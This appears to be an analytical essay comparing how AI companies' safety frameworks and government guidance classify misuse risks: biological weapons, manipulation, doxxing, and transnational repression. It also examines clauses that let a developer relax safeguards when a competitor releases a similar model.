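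If a chatbot tutors beginners in biology only as well as last year's open-weight models, OpenAI could count it as dangerous while Meta counts it as nothing new, even if the two companies agree on every test result.

### Biological help

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give biological weapons special treatment. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the version in force since July relies on risk reports, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still judges its models against a threshold for biological risk, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.2.

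OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Acting without proof of danger makes sense when one successful attack could kill thousands of people. It also means that the inclusion of biology in every framework is not evidence that AI has already changed the threat.

### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

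OpenAI used to assess how persuasive its models were before releasing them. It dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 because it judged that the likely harms fell short of its definition of severe, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating misuse.

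OpenAI kept a second list for abilities that did not yet meet its conditions but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons there, partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings. It put persuasion on neither list.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later, adding a level for "harmful manipulation". This level covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it designed the framework to address risks in proportion to their severity, and that it had refined its definitions to identify critical threats. A representative told Axios that the company was tracking models' ability to manipulate people and had developed new tests for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

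Both companies cited severity but reached opposite conclusions, possibly because they had different harms in mind. A typical influence operation would not cause thousands of deaths, but a model that could reliably change what people do in a crisis might.

Specialists interviewed for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about OpenAI's decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher found the change reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon.

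The evidence since then partly supports OpenAI. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely moved opinions, and most operators of recorded influence campaigns used AI to save labour rather than to argue more persuasively. Monitoring users detected the use of a model to rewrite articles for 70 fake local news sites, which a test of the model's persuasive power would not have done. But monitoring starts only after release, and it doesn't cover people who run open-weight models themselves. It also doesn't set a level of persuasiveness at which a company would withhold a model.

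In May 2026 manipulation reappeared in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It set three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and called its approach to manipulation exploratory.

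OpenAI treats uncertainty about biological risk more cautiously than uncertainty about manipulation. If it can't tell whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, it may add safeguards as though the model had. It has not yet set a threshold for manipulation, partly because it is unsure how to assess it. The difference in severity can justify this different treatment, but OpenAI has not said what result would change its mind about manipulation.

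OpenAI (2026) says its older framework, which omits persuasion, "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August the company said it would revise that framework, mainly in response to cyber capabilities and the dangers of training powerful models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

### European and American guidance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about an earlier draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

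OpenAI probably brought manipulation back into its documents because of the code, since it presents its 2026 framework as the summary of safety practices that the code requires. So far, though, OpenAI has named the risk without committing to a limit.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, covers only the risk a model adds. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The institute also warned that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than AI, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than the model.

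This draft differs from the company frameworks by including sexual images. Each image may harm only one person, so a rule that counted only mass casualties would exclude it. The draft shows that a government can ask developers to manage a common harm to individuals in the model itself.

CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits that study technology's effects on society, objected to the first draft in 2024 because it excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements a model makes up). They argued that people can exploit these faults deliberately, for example to spread convincing falsehoods. They warned that the omission would lead developers to think that using AI for discrimination or misinformation mattered less, although such misuse was probably at least as common as the kinds the draft covered. They also argued that the harms overlap, since sexual fakes mostly target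 women and LGBTQ people.

Their argument about frequency is a fair objection to rules that consider only the worst single event. But guidance limited to marginal risk would also require evidence that AI adds much to misinformation, and the argument doesn't provide it. The second draft still left misinformation and discrimination out of its opening examples, though the institute acknowledged that the draft didn't cover every important risk and referred developers to its other guidance.

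| Rules | Biological weapons | Manipulation | Doxxing and surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Two thresholds | Left to usage rules | No category |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Three tiers | Listed without tiers | No category |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Capability levels | Capability levels | No level |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft | Named | Not among its opening examples | Not among its opening examples |

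### Why doxxing and false news are left to other rules

Companies mostly deal with doxxing and false news through usage policies and account bans. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, and the company banned the accounts in every surveillance case it reported in September 2026. The law covers some other misuses, such as stalking, fraud and, in many US states, political advertising that uses AI without disclosing it.

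Severity explains much of this. Suppose agents doxxed 100,000 people in a year, and each victim lost $5,000 in earnings and moving costs. The total would be $500 million, which is large but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. The losses would also come from 100,000 separate incidents, whereas the numerical example in OpenAI's 2026 framework is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A common harm may never trigger such a rule if each incident is small enough. Doxxing does meet some of the Forum's other conditions, since AI makes it much easier and victims can't make an address private again once strangers know it.

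The strength of the evidence explains very little about which misuses companies and governments treat as new. In one experiment, an AI agent correctly identified the people behind two-thirds of the test accounts. The largest laboratory trial of AI help with biology did not establish that it helped beginners. If companies ranked harms by how clearly AI had changed what people can do, deanonymization would come before biological help for novices. The evidence fits the rules on false news better, because AI has clearly increased the supply of false news, but it is much less clear that it has increased the number of people misled.

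Convenience probably plays some part, since a threshold can delay a release and a usage policy never does. Etzioni wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue when it dropped persuasion, and Miranda Bogen of CDT warned against companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approached it. But convenience can't explain why companies keep costly safeguards for biology, or why Google DeepMind added manipulation just after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

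These misuses are also hard to identify in practice. A request to compare two profiles or write a persuasive email rarely shows what the user intends. What counts as false or manipulative is also often politically disputed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that countries generally agree about the risks in its members' frameworks, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks. A company that set a threshold for false news would have to decide what is false in thousands of local disputes.

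These are good reasons to put most defences outside the model, but weaker reasons not to measure the harm. A company could test each new model's ability to identify people and publish the result without promising to withhold the model.

### A separate category for repression across borders

Pundyk and colleagues at Citizen Lab argue that AI companies should treat transnational repression, in which governments pursue critics who live abroad, as its own threat category, separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations.

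Citizen Lab's director gave part of the reasoning in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee (Deibert, 2026). Foreign interference is one government meddling in another's affairs, for example by manipulating an election, and it arises from competition between states. A government hunting an exile may not care which country she lives in, except as that affects its risk of being caught. A team looking for attacks on Canadian politics could therefore miss an operation against an exile in Toronto.

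A separate category could also improve detection. In *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, Pundyk and colleagues recommend looking for a combination of activities instead of obvious keywords. Monitoring someone's social media, locating them, inferring their politics and listing their weaknesses can each look innocent, but together they suggest that a government is preparing to pressure a critic. They also want companies to preserve evidence and to report such cases in a standard way, because outsiders currently can't tell whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI see operations like those Anthropic found.

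Pundyk and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the harm being new. It starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to address harm to human rights that they are involved in. If a spy agency used a company's product, it doesn't matter whether the agency could have hired analysts instead. This test suits harms with few victims and a clear link to a product, but it can't be used to rank them, so a company would still have to decide how much effort each deserves. Detection by combination would also produce false alarms, because journalists and exile groups research hostile officials in similar ways. As of 8 November, no public response from the main AI companies had been found.

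### When a rival releases a similar model

Several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows this only if the company judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in 2025, was looser, because whether the company adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

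Such clauses take the argument that withholding help protects nobody if attackers can get it elsewhere and apply it to safeguards. In a related argument, Google says that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

OpenAI changes its baseline partway through the process. It compares a model's biological help with the tools of 2021 when deciding whether the model is dangerous, but may then consider rivals' current models when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards even if the model's help is just as dangerous as before.

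Critics predicted a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race was speeding up, and the AI critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that competition, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's conditions limit this danger, but the least careful developer would still set the minimum for everyone. If one company's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, the first company could weaken its safeguards until they stopped just over 40%, as long as the other conditions held. The rival couldn't use the same rule to go lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker. But if a third developer then released a model whose safeguards stopped only 10%, both companies could weaken theirs towards that level.

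The condition about overall risk should prevent this whenever some attackers would not or could not switch to the weaker model. But OpenAI itself judges whether attackers would switch, and it can't observe them.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which committed the company to stay more cautious than the rival and to press for regulation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 rewrite went further and abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that keeping that commitment while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

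*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously approves of the rewritten policy. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, and that the new risk reports make Anthropic more transparent, though they still depend largely on what the company chooses to report. GovAI worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything adequate in return.
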